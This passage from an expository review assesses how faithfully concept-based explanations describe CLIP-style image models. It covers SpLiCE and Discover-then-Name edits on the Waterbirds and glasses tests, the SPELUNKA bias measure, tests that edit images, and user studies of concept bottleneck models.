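The prediction held. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 19 points for glasses and by one point for gender. The gender task is a useful control because an edit that simply damaged the embedding would have lowered accuracy on both tasks. A stricter control would be another object worn on the head, such as a hat.

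The drop stops at 0.69, though. If half of the test faces wore glasses, guessing would score 0.50, so the edited embedding would still contain information about glasses. Some of it may come from related words, such as "sunglasses", or from words for things that go with glasses, such as old age. The contribution listed for "glasses" would then understate the effect of glasses on the score. If most of the faces had no glasses, 0.69 would be harder to interpret, because always answering "no glasses" could beat it. Separate figures for faces with and without glasses would show which errors the edit caused.

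### Separating birds from their backgrounds

Rao and colleagues ran a similar test on Waterbirds-100, a dataset where classifiers can use the background as a shortcut. In the training images, every landbird has a land background and every waterbird has a water background. The test images mix birds and backgrounds freely. A classifier that learned the background instead of the bird will therefore do well in training but fail on test images where the bird and background don't match.

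They trained a Discover-then-Name classifier on these images and kept only the five largest weights for each class. They then used the names of the ten concepts to sort them into birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks") and non-birds ("forest", "clic", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing"). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | All ten concepts | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
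|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8 | 89.4 | 60.8 |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3 | 86.6 | 28.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.8 |

With only the bird concepts kept, the classifier did better on both groups with an unfamiliar background and less than two points worse on each of the other two. This is good evidence that the classifier had used the background and that the concepts' names roughly identify which ones were responsible. The test lacked a control in which the concepts to keep were chosen arbitrarily. There are only 252 ways to keep five concepts out of ten, so all of them could be tried.

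The group figures also show that the concepts' names are only partly right. Without the bird concepts, the classifier classified 95.0% of landbirds on land as landbirds. If the remaining concepts responded only to the background, it would do the same for 95% of waterbirds on land and get 5% of them right. It got 28.8% right, so these concepts must also respond to the birds. Conversely, "gull" and "ducks" may respond partly to water, because with only the bird concepts left, accuracy on waterbirds was still 20 points higher on water than on land. That gap could also be because the birds are harder to see against a forest.

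Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) repeated the original work in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*. They found support for the core ideas, but weaker support than the original paper reported, and many active units did not match their assigned names.

Bhalla and colleagues tried the same kind of edit with SpLiCE, removing "bamboo", "hiking", "rainforest" and every entry containing "forest" from a linear probe. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, and accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%. They reported only the groups on land, so the edit may just have made the probe predict "waterbird" more often. That can't explain the Discover-then-Name result, because accuracy on landbirds on water improved too.

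None of these experiments edits CLIP's own classifier. The zero-shot glasses test uses embeddings that SpLiCE rebuilt, and the others use newly trained probes. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by adding back the part of the vector that its autoencoder fails to rebuild. Setting one activation to zero then removes only that unit's term from CLIP's own internal vector. The same correction would work for the "glasses" term in SpLiCE.

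### A bias in the images or in the model

Some explanations point to a bias that anyone can check by looking at the pictures. When Bhalla and colleagues averaged the SpLiCE weights for each class of CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten strongest concepts for "woman". For "man", the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then looked through the 600 pictures of women and found at least 70 that showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

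The inspection confirms that the word describes something in the pictures, but the comparison is incomplete without a count for the men, some of whom may be wearing swimming trunks. SpLiCE's weights describe the images in the dataset, so the finding doesn't show whether swimwear affects CLIP's choice between "woman" and "man". An analyst could test this by comparing CLIP's errors on women in swimwear with its errors on women in other clothes.

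Sometimes looking at the pictures rules out the dataset as the source of a concept. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's "kimono" class, although all the pictures showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP's embeddings or its training captions. The fit could also have selected "doll" because that word lies close to a mixture of other words.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, separate the two kinds of bias by comparing the images a model prefers with the whole collection. Their method has one model caption every image and another extract the objects and properties mentioned. The CLIP-style model under test then ranks the images by their similarity to a query, such as "person". For each property, the result is

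Δ = share among the top-ranked images − share among all images

If 12% of all the pictures of women showed swimwear and 12% of the top-ranked ones for "woman" did too, Δ would be zero. The collection would be biased, but the model's ranking would not add to that bias.

In a test of AIMv2, an image encoder paired with a text encoder, on a collection of faces, the query "person" gave Δ = 0.187 for "Asian woman" and 0.123 for "smiling". Parent and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection of faces to check that such associations come from the models rather than the images. Fourteen of the 15 associations found with five CLIP-style models had the same sign in both collections. Agreement in sign is a loose standard, since it counts the association between "person" and "shirt" in one version of CLIP as confirmed even though it fell from 0.061 to 0.004.

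They also prove that a poor captioning model doesn't reverse the result. If its captions mention a property in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, the measured difference is (α − β) times the true one. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for top-ranked images and the rest. If they differ, the results can show a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose half the people in each group smile, but the captions mention 90% of the smiles in the top-ranked images, which are clear portraits, and 60% in the rest. Smiles would then be reported in 45% of the first group and 30% of the second.

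Even a correct Δ shows only an association. Images with ties may rank highly for "person" because of the suits, the office or the formal pose.

### Changing the picture

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to change the cue in the image and run the original model again. Dreyer and colleagues did this for a linear classifier that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. Two of the most influential autoencoder units responded to a red or pink tint in the background, and the red one counted as evidence against melanoma. If this explanation was right, adding red to the images would make the classifier miss more melanomas.

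As predicted, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so reporting only an overall figure could have hidden the effect. A blue tint of the same strength would be a good control, because any strong change of colour might disturb the classifier.

They then trained a second classifier on embeddings with random amounts of the red-tint direction added, so that this direction no longer helped to predict the label. Adding red to the pictures now lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. This further supports the explanation, because a change aimed at the cue it named removed most of the drop in accuracy.

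The result applies to that linear classifier. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found that zero-shot classification with CLIP's text embeddings was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers trained on image embeddings, but less robust to ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and to text in the image. Auditing a linear classifier can therefore reveal shortcuts that zero-shot CLIP doesn't use and miss problems that zero-shot CLIP has.

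Researchers can test an explanation against a known answer by planting a cue in the training images. They might put a small watermark on every husky, train a probe, and check whether the explanation ranks the watermark highly. As a control, they can train a second probe with watermarks on a random half of the huskies and wolves. Its explanation should give the watermark little importance. Rane and colleagues followed this logic in their microscope-lens test on ordinary image networks.

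For CLIP-style models, Parent and colleagues report that SPELUNKA recovered a grayscale bias they had inserted and the background cue in Waterbirds. The published evidence for Waterbirds is weak because the method extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent items in the test images, which contain such backgrounds by design. A stronger result would be that water is more common among the top-ranked images for "waterbird" than in the whole test set.

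Planting a cue in zero-shot CLIP would require retraining the encoders, but an analyst can add or remove a cue in the test images and compare the predicted and actual effects. Suppose "husky" leads "wolf" by 0.05 and, according to the explanation, snow contributes 0.06 to that lead. Replacing the snow with grass should then reduce the lead by about 0.06, apart from anything the grass contributes, and change the prediction to "wolf". If the lead falls by only 0.01, the explanation is wrong about snow, even if its terms add up to the total lead. Making the same edit at the same place in pictures without snow shows how much of the change comes from the editing itself.

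Edited images can also test whether a concept is named correctly. *AnyBottle* describes automated agents that generate or alter pictures to check whether a concept responds to colour or shape. It also warns that the classifier may rely on a correctly named concept for the wrong reason.

The answer used to check an explanation can be wrong. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) introduces a method that masks groups of related pixels and measures how CLIP's output changes. Its results challenge CounterAnimals, a benchmark in which CLIP's errors are attributed mainly to backgrounds. Many of the errors came from the viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture or confusion between similar species. An explanation that left out the background would have failed a test based on that benchmark, even where the explanation was right.

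### What people prefer

Bhalla and colleagues also asked people to judge SpLiCE's explanations alongside those from the label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues and from IP-OMP, which builds a weighted sum from concepts written for the task. Participants saw twenty random ImageNet pictures that the models had classified correctly, each with six-concept explanations from two of the three methods. They rated on five-point scales how relevant the concepts were to the image and to the model's prediction, and how informative they were.

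People rated SpLiCE significantly higher than both rivals for relevance to the image and for informativeness. It also rated higher for relevance to the prediction, but Bhalla and colleagues claim no significant difference there.

That second question comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but the participants had no way to answer it because they could see the picture, the predicted class and the words, but not what the model had computed. A word that fits both the picture and the class looks relevant, whether or not the model used it. For a husky in the snow, "fur, pointed ears, sled dog" would probably get high ratings even if the classifier had responded only to the snow. A program that wrote sensible captions without any access to CLIP could do well in the same study.

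Researchers call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it describes what the model does. People's ratings measure plausibility. Showing only correct predictions makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model is then more likely to have used the features that identify the object. A faithful explanation of a misclassified picture often has to look wrong, so selecting methods by their ratings can favour those that hide a model's mistakes. The debugging task in Shang and colleagues' study avoided part of this problem by counting people's answers as right only if the classifier's prediction changed.

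*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) added possibly spurious words to a model's concept list, showed people which concepts the model relied on, and asked them to mark those that seemed irrelevant or non-causal. Human judgement is useful here because people know that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. But the task takes the list of concepts as given, so it can't test whether the model really relied on them.

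People may also overlook a shortcut even when an explanation shows it. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept explanation showed that the AI had used the background in its decision. A faithful explanation that ranks "snow" first would do little to help such readers unless someone told them why the background matters.

### Whether explanations help people decide

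A more demanding kind of study measures how well people do a task with and without the explanation. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments with 705 participants in total. Participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent in one experiment and told two species of sparrow apart in the other. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The models had learned their concepts from labelled examples and used only six, to keep the explanations manageable. The table shows the participants' accuracy in percent.

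| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted class | 81 | 79 |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| The same, with concepts that users can change | 83 | 83 |

People were two to four points more accurate with the concepts and the predicted class than with the predicted class alone, but none of these differences was significant. The model alone was right 80% of the time, so people with the full explanation did only slightly better than if they had always accepted its answer.

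The results are mixed for items that the model got wrong. With the emails, people who saw the concepts were right on 68% of these items, compared with 55% for people who saw only the predicted class. With the sparrows, the published averages imply that the figures were roughly 69% for people without help, 55% for people who saw the class, 50% for people who also saw the concepts, and 60% for people who could change the concepts. None of the sparrow differences was significant, but they give no sign that seeing the concepts helped people avoid the model's mistakes.

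Changing the concepts may help more than reading them. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the pictures where they made a change and 79% of those where they didn't. About a third of participants never changed anything. When they were excluded, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly better than with the predicted class alone. The participants who made changes may simply have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding participants who made no changes in the email study brought no such gain. They suggest that the explanations help when the task is hard for the user and the concepts are easy to see.

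Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found less benefit. In their studies, 12 people with dermatology expertise diagnosed skin lesions using concept bottleneck models, and 104 other people used them to play blackjack. The explanations made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and some of the added trust was misplaced. The groups were small, with 13 people in each version of the blackjack study, so the studies could have missed a moderate benefit.

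In a bottleneck model, the displayed concepts are the inputs to the final decision, so these studies show that even an explanation directly linked to the prediction may help users little. There is no reason to expect an explanation of CLIP with a less direct link to help more. However, none of the studies tested explanations of zero-shot CLIP, and task accuracy depends on the skill of the user and the model as well as the quality of the explanation.

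Asking people to predict the model's behaviour separates these more clearly. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this and found that adding concepts to example images hardly improved people's predictions. A similar test for CLIP could show people a picture with its explanation, ask which class the model will choose after the snow is removed, and compare their answers with CLIP's prediction for the edited picture. A second group would get explanations taken from other pictures of the same class. If both groups predict equally well, people are relying on what they know about huskies and wolves, and not on any information in the explanation about the model's decision on that picture.
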